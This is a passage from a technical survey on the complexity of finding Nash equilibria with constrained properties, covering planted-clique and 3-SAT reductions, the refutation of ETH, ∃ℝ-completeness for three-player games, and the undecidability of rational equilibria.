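In Hazan and Krauthgamer's game, as in Gilboa and Zemel's clique game, each player can name a vertex. Instead of guessing a single vertex, however, a player can choose from a large number of lists. Each list is a random set of vertices, which contains any given vertex with probability 1/16. The payoffs are:

| | Player 2 names j | Player 2 plays a list |
|---|---|---|
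| **Player 1 names i** | Both get 1 if i = j or an edge joins i and j, and 0 otherwise | If i is on the list, player 1 gets −12 and player 2 gets 12. Otherwise both get 0 |
| **Player 1 plays a list** | If j is on the list, player 1 gets 12 and player 2 gets −12. Otherwise both get 0 | Both get 0 |

Suppose both players name each of the k planted vertices with probability 1/k. Edges join all of these vertices, so each player gets 1. Naming another vertex earns at most 1. Playing a list earns 12 times the share of the planted vertices that are on it, which is 12/16 = 3/4 on average. A list earns more than 1 only if it contains more than 1/12 of the planted vertices. If k is a large enough multiple of log n, it is very unlikely that any list does, and the planted clique then gives an exact Nash equilibrium with welfare 2.

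For the other direction, suppose an algorithm has found an ε-equilibrium with welfare at least 2 − 2ε, where ε = 1/600 in terms of these unscaled payoffs. Hazan and Krauthgamer recover the planted clique from it as follows:

1. **Remove the lists.** When anyone plays a list, one player gains what the other loses, so the welfare comes only from naming vertices. Each player must therefore name vertices with probability at least 1 − ε. Dropping the lists and rescaling the remaining probabilities gives a 0.08-equilibrium whose welfare is at least as high.
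2. **Show that the players spread their probability.** There are so many lists that, for a suitable constant c, every set of c·log₂ n vertices appears in full on at least one of them. If a player gave such a set a total probability above 1/6, the opponent could switch to that list and earn more than 12/6 = 2. The opponent currently gets at most 1, so this would not be a 0.08-equilibrium.
3. **Find two sets with many edges between them.** Consider the vertices that have an edge to player 1's vertex (or coincide with it) with probability at least 4/5. Player 2 must name these at least half of the time, or else moving probability to them would gain more than 0.08. By step 2, there are more than c·log₂ n of them, and we choose c·log₂ n of them as a set T. A similar argument for player 1 gives a set S of the same size such that edges join at least 3/5 of the pairs between S and T.
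4. **Find the clique.** Chance alone would join only about half of those pairs, so at least 1/20 of S must belong to the planted clique. S has only c·log₂ n vertices and thus n^c subsets, so an algorithm can examine all of them in polynomial time and pick out a clique of 100 log₂ n vertices. Almost all of these are planted vertices, because chance cliques are much smaller. The other planted vertices are the ones with edges to nearly all of them.

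The last step needs some care, because the search for the first clique has already used information about the edges. So Hazan and Krauthgamer randomly split the graph into several parts and test the vertices of one part against a clique found in another, because the edges between the parts did not influence which clique the algorithm found.

A polynomial-time algorithm for near-best ε-equilibria would thus find planted cliques whose size is a constant times log n. But the game has more than n^800 strategies per player, so the result does not apply to games of a realistic size. The payoffs also range from −12 to 12, so scaling them to lie between 0 and 1 reduces ε from 1/600 to 1/14,400. The result therefore leaves open whether a much coarser approximation is easy to find.

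### Extending the result to every ε below 1/2

Austrin and colleagues proved that it is not. They changed the payoffs so that no scaling is needed:

| | Player 2 names j | Player 2 plays a list |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 names i** | Both get α if i = j or an edge joins i and j, and 0 otherwise | Player 2 gets 1 if i is on the list and 0 otherwise. Player 1 gets 0 |
| **Player 1 plays a list** | Player 1 gets 1 if j is on the list and 0 otherwise. Player 2 gets 0 | Both get γ |

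Here α is slightly above 1/2, γ is 1/3, and each list contains any given vertex with probability 1/3. Two players who name vertices joined by an edge receive a total of 2α, slightly more than 1. All other outcomes give a total of at most 1, so an equilibrium with near-best welfare must consist almost entirely of such pairs. If a player nearly always names one of a few vertices, the opponent can find a list that contains all of them and earn almost 1 instead of α. The opponent would gain almost 1/2 by switching to that list, so this cannot happen in an ε-equilibrium with ε below 1/2 if α is close enough to 1/2.

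So for every ε below 1/2, finding an ε-equilibrium with near-best welfare is as hard as finding a planted clique whose size is some constant times log n. How close the welfare must be to the best depends on ε. At ε = 0.4, their proof covers algorithms that come within about 0.0065 of the best exact equilibrium's welfare. The threshold of 1/2 is exact, because their polynomial-time algorithm always finds a 1/2-equilibrium with at least as much welfare as the best exact equilibrium.

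With other values of α and γ, the same construction shows that even a small fraction of the best welfare can be hard to achieve. When ε = 0.0004, for example, some games have an exact equilibrium in which each player gets 0.9, but finding an ε-equilibrium with an average payoff of just 0.1 is as hard as finding a planted clique. The players can always play lists instead, but this gives each of them only 0.08. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that no constant share of the best welfare is achievable in polynomial time, so their result has a counterpart for approximate equilibria, at least when ε is very small.

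Austrin and colleagues proved similar results for two other properties:

- **A second equilibrium.** For small ε, it is hard to decide whether a game has two ε-equilibria at a distance of at least 3ε from each other. The proof gives each player an extra strategy, much like the fallback strategies in the NP-hardness proofs. Both players choosing it is always an equilibrium, and finding a clearly different one reveals the planted clique.
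- **Small supports.** For every ε below 1/2, it is hard to find an ε-equilibrium in which each player uses at most ½ log₂ N strategies, even when one exists. At ε = 1/2 this is easy, since the simple three-step method uses at most two strategies per player.

### How well supported is the planted clique conjecture?

Despite decades of work, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for cliques much smaller than √n, according to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (September 2026). Proofs that do not depend on any conjecture also rule out certain random local searches, algorithms that use only statistical averages or low-degree polynomials of the input, and the sum-of-squares method. The sum-of-squares method solves a series of increasingly large semidefinite programs, which generalise linear programs and are among the most powerful general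 tools for approximation. Feige and Krauthgamer showed that the related Lovász–Schrijver series needs about log n levels even to find a clique of size n^(0.49), and solving a program at that level takes quasi-polynomial time. A different kind of algorithm might still succeed.

Braverman and colleagues think the conjecture's main weakness is that it concerns random graphs. Random instances of a problem are often easy even when its worst instances are hard, and the conjecture probably can't be derived from a standard worst-case assumption, such as the hardness of SAT. Hirahara and Shimizu (2024) partly answer this concern in *Planted Clique Conjectures Are Equivalent* by proving that most versions of the conjecture are equivalent, including one about the worst case among graphs that have no short description. An algorithm that finds the clique only occasionally would also lead to one that almost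 never fails.

### From 3-SAT to a game

Braverman and colleagues reduced 3-SAT to the welfare problem to avoid random instances. Deligkas and colleagues later strengthened the result with a simpler game, which we describe here. Both reductions go through a free game, in which a referee picks two questions independently and uniformly at random and sends one to each of two partners. Each partner answers without knowing the other's question, and both win if the referee accepts the pair of answers. The value of the game is the partners' highest possible probability of winning.

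The construction starts with a formula of size n, counting both variables and clauses:

1. **Make every failure large.** An unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that violates only one clause, which is hard to detect. The PCP theorem, a central result of complexity theory, turns the formula into one of size m = n·polylog n, where "polylog n" stands for some fixed power of log n. If the original formula is satisfiable, so is the new one. Otherwise, every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the new formula's clauses.
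2. **Divide the new formula into groups.** Split the variables into √m groups and the clauses into √m groups, each with at most 2√m members. One can do this so that no group of variables has more than a constant number of connections to any group of clauses.
3. **Define the free game.** The referee sends a random group of variables to one partner and a random group of clauses to the other. The first partner assigns truth values to the variables in the group, and the second assigns truth values to all variables in the clauses. The referee accepts if the second partner's values satisfy all the clauses and the partners agree on every variable they share.

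If the formula is satisfiable, the partners can agree on a satisfying assignment in advance and always win. Otherwise, the first partner's answers to all possible questions together form an assignment that violates a fixed share of the clauses. To satisfy such a clause, the second partner must give some variable a different value than the first partner did, and the referee notices if the first partner's group includes that variable. Because there are m pairs of groups, the number of violated clauses is proportional to m, and each pair has only a few connections within it, the partners lose on at least a fixed share of the pairs.

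To turn this into a bimatrix game, let each player choose a question and an answer to it, and pay both players 1 if the referee would accept and 0 otherwise. But the players now pick their own questions, so they could always pick one pair that is easy to answer and get 1 each, whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

Deligkas and colleagues prevent this by allowing each player to bet on half of the opponent's questions instead. A successful bet wins slightly less than 4 from the opponent, and an unsuccessful one wins nothing. If the opponent picks all questions equally often, every bet succeeds half the time and earns slightly less than 2 on average. If the opponent clearly prefers some questions, a bet on the right half earns 2 or more on average. A player who currently gets about 1 can therefore gain just under 1 by switching to a bet when the opponent's choices are even, and more when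 they are clearly uneven. With ε set between these two gains, both players choose their questions almost evenly in every ε-equilibrium with high welfare, as the referee would.

The payoffs lie between −4 and 4, so scaling them divides ε by 8, which is why their theorem holds for every ε below 1/8. Even if the formula is satisfiable, the players can gain almost ε by betting, so the good profile is only an ε-equilibrium. The theorem therefore compares an algorithm's welfare with that of the best ε-equilibrium. In Braverman and colleagues' game, a satisfiable formula gives an exact equilibrium, but the penalties are so large that the result holds only for a small unspecified ε.

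### How large the game is

Each question has up to about 2^(2√m) answers, or a constant power of this for the clause groups. There are fewer than 2^(√m) ways to choose half of the questions. A formula of size n therefore becomes a game with N = 2^(√n·polylog n) strategies per player.

For example, if we ignore constants and powers of log n, a formula with n = 10,000 variables is split into 100 groups of 100. Each group has 2^100 possible assignments, so the game has about N = 10^32 strategies, far fewer than the 10^3010 assignments to the whole formula. Exhaustive search for the best approximate equilibrium takes about N^(log N) steps. Since log₂ N is about 107, that is about 2^11,400 steps, no better than trying all 2^10,000 assignments. A much faster algorithm for the game would therefore also solve 3-SAT much faster.

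If 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, as ETH claimed, the same calculation shows that finding a near-best ε-equilibrium takes time at least N^(log N/(log log N)^b) for some constant b. This nearly matches exhaustive search. Deligkas and colleagues note that Braverman and colleagues' original proof gives a slightly weaker bound, N^((log N)^(1−o(1))), because it uses a version of the PCP theorem that lengthens the formula more. (Here o(1) stands for a quantity that approaches 0 as the game grows.)

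Deligkas and colleagues extended the lower bound to ten decision problems about ε-equilibria, for ε below 1/8, by adding a row and a column to the game. It is always an exact equilibrium for both players to choose their new strategies, which gives each a payoff of 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, both players choose their new strategy with probability above 6/7 in every ε-equilibrium. If it is satisfiable, there is also an ε-equilibrium that avoids the new strategies. It is therefore hard to decide, for example, whether player 1 can avoid a given strategy in an ε-equilibrium, whether some ε-equilibrium has welfare below a given amount, or whether player 1 can avoid playing any single strategy with high probability.

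Properties that require a large support or a particular strategy are studied using a stricter definition, the well-supported ε-equilibrium, in which every strategy that a player uses must earn within ε of the best response. This prevents a player from satisfying the property by giving a bad strategy a tiny probability.

### What the refutation of ETH changes

OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n·log log n/√log n)), according to Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^(o(n)) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a similar result the same week. AI models at the two companies found these proofs. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an elementary 18-page proof, which *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes.

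The new result refutes every common version of ETH. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) distinguishes the original ETH, which one could refute with a different algorithm for each constant c, from a version that takes a single algorithm to refute. Both are false because the new result gives one algorithm whose exponent eventually falls below cn for every c. This algorithm is deterministic, so it also refutes the randomised version of ETH, which an earlier proof by Deligkas and colleagues relied on.

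The reductions are still correct. Only the assumption about 3-SAT has failed, and we can replace it with a weaker one. Brunner and colleagues still consider it plausible that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^c) for any c below 1. Braverman, Deligkas and their colleagues wrote before the refutation and did not state their results under this weaker assumption, but the consequence is easy to derive.

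Suppose that for some δ > 0, an algorithm finds near-best ε-equilibria in time N^((log N)^(1−δ)), which equals 2^((log N)^(2−δ)). In the games built from formulas, log N is √n·polylog n, so the algorithm runs in time 2^(n^(1−δ/2)·polylog n). Writing out the game adds little to this. We could then solve 3-SAT in time 2^(n^c) for every c above 1 − δ/2, contrary to the assumption. So under this assumption, the problem takes time N^((log N)^(1−o(1))).

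The same calculation works for other assumptions. In each row of the table, n is the size of the formula and N is the number of strategies per player.

| If 3-SAT needs time at least | A near-best ε-equilibrium takes time at least | Is the assumption still possible? |
|---|---|---|
| 2^(cn) for some c > 0 (ETH) | N^(log N/(log log N)^b) for some b | No |
| 2^(n/(log n)^a) for some a | N^(log N/(log log N)^b) for some larger b | Yes |
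| 2^(n^(1−o(1))) | N^((log N)^(1−o(1))) | Yes |
| 2^(n^(3/4)) | N^((log N)^(1/2−o(1))) | Yes |

The second row shows that very little may have been lost. The original bound includes slack of a power of log log N, which corresponds to a power of log n in the exponent for 3-SAT. The new algorithm reduces that exponent by a factor of less than √log n. If no algorithm ever reduces it by more than some fixed power of log n, a bound of the same form still holds.

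An even weaker assumption is enough to rule out polynomial time. Braverman and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a polynomial-time algorithm for near-best equilibria would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(√n·polylog n). The new algorithm is much slower than this. If we ignore constant factors and let n be 2^64, its exponent is about three quarters of n, whereas √n is one four-billionth of n.

### Why the faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not solve the game

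The reductions turn formulas into games, so a faster algorithm for games would help with formulas, but not the other way round. Using the new algorithm to speed up games would require translating a game into a formula with very few variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains this limitation for several graph problems, whose natural translations into formulas use about n·log n variables. The extra factor of log n more than cancels the speedup.

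For approximate equilibria, the mismatch is much greater. Describing a pair of samples takes only about log² N bits, but a formula with that many variables can have only about (log² N)³ different three-variable clauses, far too few to describe a table with N² payoffs. A direct translation would need a number of variables that grows like a power of N, and even a subexponential algorithm would then be much slower than exhaustive search, which takes time 2^(O(log² N)). The same applies to the planted clique problem, where exhaustive search is also quasi-polynomial, so the refutation of ETH does not weaken the planted clique conjecture.

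The NP-hardness results for exact equilibria are unaffected too, since they never relied on ETH.

### Finding any approximate equilibrium

Neither line of evidence applies without the welfare requirement, because an ε-equilibrium always exists. Austrin and colleagues therefore warned in 2011 that their results should not be taken as evidence that finding an arbitrary ε-equilibrium is hard. Evidence that it is hard came later and depends on a conjecture about PPAD.

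ETH for PPAD is the conjecture that End-of-the-Line, the problem that defines PPAD, requires time 2^(n/polylog n) when its two circuits have total size n. Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that if this conjecture is true, then for some fixed ε > 0, finding any ε-equilibrium of a bimatrix game requires quasi-polynomial time.

Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, used an AI model to prove a lower bound on how the running time grows as ε shrinks. The bound, N^((log N/ε²)^(1−o(1))), nearly matches the N^(O(log N/ε²)) of exhaustive search. Earlier methods gave only 1/ε in place of 1/ε² because they split the underlying problem into equally large groups for the two players. Golowich gives one player a few large groups and the other many small ones, and restricts the first player to a carefully chosen subset of the possible answers to keep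 the game small.

Golowich's bound also assumes a PPAD version of the PCP theorem, which states that in certain large networks of players, it is hard even to find strategies with which most players, rather than all of them, are close to a best response. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since proved this.

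The new algorithm for 3-SAT speeds up End-of-the-Line a little, because the two circuits can check whether a vertex is a solution, and one can therefore write the search as a formula whose size is proportional to that of the circuits. The algorithm would have refuted the conjecture along with ETH if the conjecture had required time 2^(cn). But Deng and colleagues point out that its original form already allows savings of a power of log n in the exponent, so the new algorithm does not contradict it.

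The table compares the two problems for bimatrix games. The figure of 0.3095 comes from Li and Li's algorithm.

| ε | Finding any ε-equilibrium | Finding one with near-best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Below a tiny constant | Not polynomial if ETH for PPAD holds | Not polynomial if the planted clique conjecture holds |
| From that constant to 0.3095 | Unknown | Not polynomial if the planted clique conjecture holds |
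| Above 0.3095 and below 1/2 | Polynomial | Not polynomial if the planted clique conjecture holds |
| 1/2 | Polynomial | Polynomial |

The hardness of 3-SAT provides separate evidence for the last column when ε is below 1/8 and the benchmark is the best ε-equilibrium. For ε between 1/8 and 1/2, the evidence relies only on the planted clique conjecture.

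## What changes with three or more players?

With two players, a pair of supports is enough to verify that a constrained equilibrium exists, because the remaining conditions are linear. This fails with three players. Suppose the players choose strategies i, j and k with probabilities x_i, y_j and z_k, and player 1's payoff is A_ijk. Player 1's expected payoff from strategy i is then the sum of A_ijk·y_j·z_k over all j and k. Each term multiplies two unknowns, so linear programming no longer applies.

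### A game with no rational equilibrium

The solution may also involve irrational numbers, even if all payoffs are rational. *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014) credits this discovery to Nash's 1951 paper. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) gives a small example. Player 1 chooses A or B, player 2 chooses top or bottom, and player 3 chooses left or right. Players 2 and 3 each get the payoff in the table, and player 1's payoff is minus the sum of theirs.

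| | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Let q be the probability of top and r the probability of left. On average, players 2 and 3 each get q + r if player 1 chooses A, and 3 − 2q − 2r + qr if player 1 chooses B.

If player 1 always chose A, the others would play top and left, and B would be better for player 1. If player 1 always chose B, they would play bottom and right, and A would be better. Player 1 must therefore randomise, which requires the two averages to be equal:

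q + r = 3 − 2q − 2r + qr.

Players 2 and 3 must randomise too. If one of them did not, both would play either top and left or bottom and right, and player 1 would no longer be indifferent. Players 2 and 3 have symmetric roles, so the probability that makes one indifferent is the same as the probability that makes the other indifferent, and q equals r. The equation becomes q² − 6q + 3 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is 3 − √6, or about 0.551. Player 1 chooses A with probability 1 − 1/√6, or about 0.592. The game has no other equilibrium.

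An irrational number can still have a short description, such as "the solution of q² − 6q + 3 = 0 between 0 and 1". But in larger games the equations can build on each other. If one probability is 1/2 and each later one is the square of the one before, then after 40 squarings the denominator has about a trillion binary digits. Berthelsen and Hansen point out that even a rational equilibrium may therefore be too long to write down. Nobody knows of a kind of certificate that is always short, so researchers use a different complexity class for these problems.

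### The class ∃ℝ

The existential theory of the reals is the set of true statements of the form "there are real numbers x₁, …, x_n that satisfy Φ", where Φ is made of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients, joined by "and", "or" and "not". The class ∃ℝ contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether a statement of this form is true. *Beyond Bits* (2026) describes ∃ℝ as a real-number analogue of NP, in which the certificate is a list of real numbers and the checker can do exact arithmetic with them.

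Deciding whether a system of quadratic equations has a real solution is ∃ℝ-complete, because extra unknowns let us rewrite inequalities and higher powers as quadratic equations. Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow (2024), in *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class*, give the example "x < y and x² = 2". We can replace the inequality with the equation (y − x)·z² = 1, which has a real solution z exactly when y is greater than x. Higher powers can be reduced in a similar way, so x³ = 5 becomes u = x² and u·x = 5.

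NP is contained in ∃ℝ, because an unknown can stand for a truth value. For example, the clause "x₁ or not x₂" becomes "x₁ = 1 or x₂ = 0". John Canny proved in 1988 that ∃ℝ is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers doubt that ∃ℝ equals NP. No one has shown that NP contains even the very special case of deciding whether a sum of square roots of integers is at least a given integer.

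PSPACE remained the best known upper bound on ∃ℝ until 2026, when two proofs placed ∃ℝ in the counting hierarchy. For a problem in NP, the answer is yes if at least one certificate passes a test. At the first level of the counting hierarchy, more than half of the certificates must pass. Higher levels nest a fixed number of these conditions, as in "for most y₁, for most y₂". *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (2026) placed the corresponding problem for complex numbers in the hierarchy in February. In June, *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (2026) still listed the real case as open.

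*∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) gives a proof by ChatGPT that ∃ℝ lies within the fourth level of the counting hierarchy. OpenAI published a similar proof in October that places it within level 26. The proof in Meiburg's paper first combines the equations into one polynomial F that is never negative and equals zero exactly at the solutions. If there is no solution, F stays above a tiny positive bound computable in advance. Adding very small sixth powers of the n unknowns leaves at most 5ⁿ points, real or complex, where F could be lowest. The system is solvable exactly when F is below the bound at one of the real points. There are too many points to list, but sums and products over all of them can be computed within the counting hierarchy. In a suitable product, the non-real points come in pairs that do not affect the sign, so the sign shows whether F is below the bound at any real point.

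The known inclusions are now NP ⊆ ∃ℝ ⊆ counting hierarchy ⊆ PSPACE. An ∃ℝ-complete problem can therefore be PSPACE-complete only if PSPACE is contained in the fourth level of the counting hierarchy, which researchers do not expect. The new bound does not make these problems easy, because even the first level of the hierarchy contains NP.

### Equilibria as polynomial conditions

Most questions about constrained equilibria are easy to place in ∃ℝ. Let E_i be what strategy i earns player 1 on average, which is the sum of A_ijk·y_j·z_k over all j and k. The conditions for player 1 are:

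- The x_i are at least 0 and add up to 1.
- E_i ≤ v₁ for every i.
- x_i·(v₁ − E_i) = 0 for every i.

The last condition ensures that every strategy played with positive probability earns exactly v₁, so we don't need to guess the supports. Players 2 and 3 have similar conditions. We add v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ w to set a welfare target, x_i > 0 to require a strategy, and x_i = 0 to forbid one. To require two distinct equilibria, we write the conditions twice with separate unknowns and require at least one probability to differ.

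Membership in ∃ℝ is harder to prove for Pareto-optimal and strong equilibria, because their definitions require that no alternative profile is an improvement, while ∃ℝ allows only existential quantifiers. Berthelsen and Hansen proved membership for any fixed number of players m, comparing an equilibrium with other mixed-strategy profiles rather than with all distributions over outcomes. If some group can improve on the equilibrium, it can do so with at most m strategies per player. There are only polynomially many such sets of strategies, and for each of them a known procedure turns "no improvement exists" into an equivalent condition on the equilibrium alone.

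Gatti, Rocco and Sandholm earlier claimed that deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists is NP-complete for a fixed number of players, since they could check any given rational profile in polynomial time. Berthelsen and Hansen pointed out that this reasoning is wrong because a game's only strong equilibria may be irrational, or rational but exponentially long to write down.

### Turning equations into a game

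Schaefer and Štefankovič proved the first ∃ℝ-completeness result about equilibria. They showed that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a three-player game has an equilibrium in which no strategy has probability above 1/2. They turned a system of equations into a question about fixed points of a polynomial function on a ball, then used an existing construction that turns such functions into games by way of a ten-player game. Hansen later found a direct reduction, and Berthelsen and Hansen built theirs on it.

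The method starts with a system of quadratic equations and scales the unknowns down so that they can serve as probabilities. If the system is solvable, it has a solution whose size is at most doubly exponential in the system's length. Repeated squaring gives a number s small enough to offset this size, so we can replace each unknown t with t′/s and multiply the equations by s². A shift then makes the unknowns positive.

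Player 2's probabilities x_i now stand for the unknowns, and player 3's probabilities y_i for a second copy of them. Each player also has one extra strategy that takes up the remaining probability. Take the equation 2t² = 1, whose positive solution is 1/√2, or about 0.707. With x₁ and y₁ standing for t, we need x₁ = y₁ and 2x₁y₁ = 1. Since x₁ + x₂ = 1 and y₁ + y₂ = 1, we can rewrite these so that every term contains one probability of each player:

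- x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ = 0
- x₁y₁ − x₁y₂ − x₂y₁ − x₂y₂ = 0

Player 1 chooses one of the two equations and bets on whether its left side is positive or negative. The table shows player 1's payoffs. Players 2 and 3 each lose half of what player 1 wins.

| Player 1's bet | x₁, y₁ | x₁, y₂ | x₂, y₁ | x₂, y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First is positive** | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **First is negative** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
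| **Second is positive** | 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| **Second is negative** | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Expected payoffs reproduce the equation's arithmetic. Players 2 and 3 randomise independently, so the outcome (x₁, y₂) has probability x₁·y₂. Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of these products, with the payoffs as coefficients. A bet on "positive" therefore has an expected payoff of exactly twice the left side of the equation, and a bet on "negative" has the negative of that amount.

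If players 2 and 3 both play their first strategy with probability 1/√2, player 1 earns 0 from every bet. If player 1 chooses all four bets equally often, players 2 and 3 also get 0 whatever they do. Together, these strategies form an equilibrium in which everyone gets 0. If players 2 and 3 use probability 0.7 instead, the left side of the second equation is −0.02, and player 1 can earn 0.04 by betting that it is negative.

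The same holds for any system of equations. In an equilibrium where everyone gets 0, player 1 has no winning bet, so every equation must hold exactly. The payoffs in each cell add up to zero, so the players can all get at least 0 only if they all get exactly 0. It is therefore ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a three-player zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which each player gets at least 0.

Two-player zero-sum games are easy to solve, but three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard as general bimatrix games. This is because we can turn any bimatrix game into a three-player zero-sum game by adding a player who has a single strategy and whose payoff is the negative of the sum of the other two.

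### Adding a fallback strategy

The betting game always has some equilibrium, even when the equations have no solution. To turn "a solution exists" into "a second equilibrium exists", Berthelsen and Hansen gave each player an extra strategy, which we call f as in the satisfiability game. They used several versions of the payoffs. One of them is:

| Who plays f | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Nobody | As in the betting game |
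| One player | 0 for that player, −3 for each of the others |
| Two players | −2 for everyone |
| All three | −1 for everyone |

All three players choosing f is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to another strategy gets −2 instead of −1. Whenever at least one other player plays f, f gives a player exactly 1 more than any other strategy. So if one player always plays f, the others will too.

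In an equilibrium where no player always plays f, the players' mixtures over the old strategies must form an equilibrium of the betting game, because the choice between those strategies matters only when nobody plays f. In any equilibrium of that game, player 1 gets at least 0, since randomising evenly over all bets guarantees it. Players 2 and 3 therefore get at most 0 each.

Now suppose that someone sometimes plays f. Then player 2 or player 3 has an opponent who sometimes plays f. For that player, f is at least as good as the old strategies when the opponents avoid it, and better when an opponent plays it. That player would always play f, which contradicts the assumption. Therefore, nobody plays f. Players 2 and 3 could switch to f and get 0, so they must already be getting 0. Player 1 then gets 0 as well, and the equations have a solution.

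Conversely, if the equations have a solution, the equilibrium that gives everyone 0 remains, since switching to f also gives 0. The new game therefore has a second equilibrium exactly when the system is solvable. For example, with the equation t² = −1, player 1 would always have a winning bet, players 2 and 3 would prefer f, and the fallback would be the only equilibrium.

In the same game, the fallback equilibrium has welfare (total payoff) −3 and any other equilibrium has welfare 0, so it is ∃ℝ-hard to decide whether some equilibrium has welfare at least 0. The fallback is neither Pareto-optimal nor strong, but if the system is solvable, some equilibrium is both, so it is also ∃ℝ-hard to decide whether an equilibrium of either kind exists.

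### Which properties are ∃ℝ-complete?

Berthelsen and Hansen credit many of the earlier results to two groups. Garg, Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod started from Schaefer and Štefankovič's theorem and added questions about payoffs, uniqueness and particular strategies. Bilò and Mavronicolas then extended the list. Every result in the table holds with three players, and adding players who have no influence on the game extends the results to any larger fixed number.

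| Is there an equilibrium… | ∃ℝ-completeness first proved by | In three-player zero-sum games |
|---|---|---|
| in which no strategy has probability above u? | Schaefer and Štefankovič | ∃ℝ-complete |
| in which each player gets at least w? | Garg, Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod | ∃ℝ-complete |
| in which each player gets at most w? | Bilò and Mavronicolas | ∃ℝ-complete |
| with welfare at least w, or at most w? | Bilò and Mavronicolas | Trivial, welfare is always 0 |
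| other than a given one? | Garg, Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod | ∃ℝ-complete |
| that uses certain strategies, or avoids them? | Garg, Mehta, Vazirani and Yazdanbod | ∃ℝ-complete |
| with at least k strategies per player, or at most k? | Bilò and Mavronicolas | ∃ℝ-complete |
| that is not strong? | Bilò and Mavronicolas | ∃ℝ-complete |
| that is strong? | Berthelsen and Hansen | Left open |
| that is not Pareto-optimal? | Bilò and Mavronicolas | Trivial, the answer is no |
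| that is Pareto-optimal? | Berthelsen and Hansen | Trivial, the answer is yes |

Symmetric games are no easier. Berthelsen and Hansen raise the payoffs in the betting game to make them positive, then let each player choose any of the three roles. If two players choose the same role, everyone gets 0. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same strategy, so they are most likely to choose three different roles if each picks every role with probability 1/3, which succeeds in 6 of the 27 combinations. A symmetric equilibrium therefore reaches the highest possible payoff only if the roles are equally likely and the equations hold. Berthelsen and Hansen also proved that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a symmetric three-player game has a non-symmetric equilibrium, a problem that is NP-complete with two players. *Existential Theory of the Reals Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria*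 (2020) extends this kind of hardness to stochastic games.

### Rational and irrational equilibria

With three players, a user might also ask whether the game has an equilibrium with only rational probabilities, or one with at least one irrational probability.

Berthelsen and Hansen proved that deciding whether a game has an irrational equilibrium is ∃ℝ-hard. They added the equation t² = 2, with a new unknown t, to an arbitrary system. Every solution of the enlarged system contains an irrational number, so the game built from it has an irrational equilibrium exactly when the original system is solvable. They did not know whether the problem is decidable, but a short argument shows that some algorithm always answers it correctly. The set of equilibria is defined by polynomial conditions, so it has finitely many connected pieces. If a piece contains more than one point, at least one probability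 varies continuously along it and takes irrational values. Otherwise there are only finitely many equilibria, and an algorithm can compute each one and check whether it is rational.

Deciding whether a game has a rational equilibrium is much harder. This problem belongs to the existential theory of the rationals, in which the unknowns must be fractions. Berthelsen and Hansen needed an irrational fallback equilibrium for their reduction, so they gave each player two fallback strategies and added one sixth of the payoffs from the game with √6 to the fallback payoffs. A rational equilibrium then exists only if the system has a rational solution.

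They had to assume, however, that any system with a rational solution has one inside the unit ball, where the squares of the unknowns add up to at most 1. Over the reals, the bound on the size of solutions makes it possible to shrink the unknowns, but no such bound was available for rational solutions. Nobody knew whether the existential theory of the rationals was decidable, and Schaefer and colleagues still listed the question about rational equilibria as open in 2024.

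In October 2026 OpenAI proved that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a rational solution. This question is the rational version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which originally asked about integer solutions and has been known to be undecidable in that form since 1970 (Gasarch, 2026, *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*). According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the rational version stayed open because nobody could express "x is an integer" through the existence of rational solutions to an equation, a step the new proof avoids. Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, showed that the rational version is already undecidable for equations with 38 unknowns.

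This also settles the question about rational equilibria, because we can always meet Berthelsen and Hansen's assumption:

1. Replace each unknown x_i with y_i/t and multiply the quadratic equations by t². Shrinking t and all the y_i by the same factor now leaves the equations valid, so we can make them all at most 1 in absolute value.
2. Add the equation w² − 2 = t·v, with new unknowns v and w. This rules out t = 0, because no rational number has the square 2.
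3. If t is not 0, choose a rational w so close to √2 that w² − 2 is no larger than t in absolute value. Then v is at most 1 in absolute value, even if t is tiny.

All unknowns are now at most 2 in absolute value, so dividing them by a fixed number moves the solution into the unit ball. Berthelsen and Hansen's reduction then applies to every system. It is therefore undecidable whether a three-player game has a rational equilibrium, even if the game is zero-sum. An algorithm that tries all rational profiles one by one will eventually find a rational equilibrium if one exists, but no algorithm can always detect that none exists.

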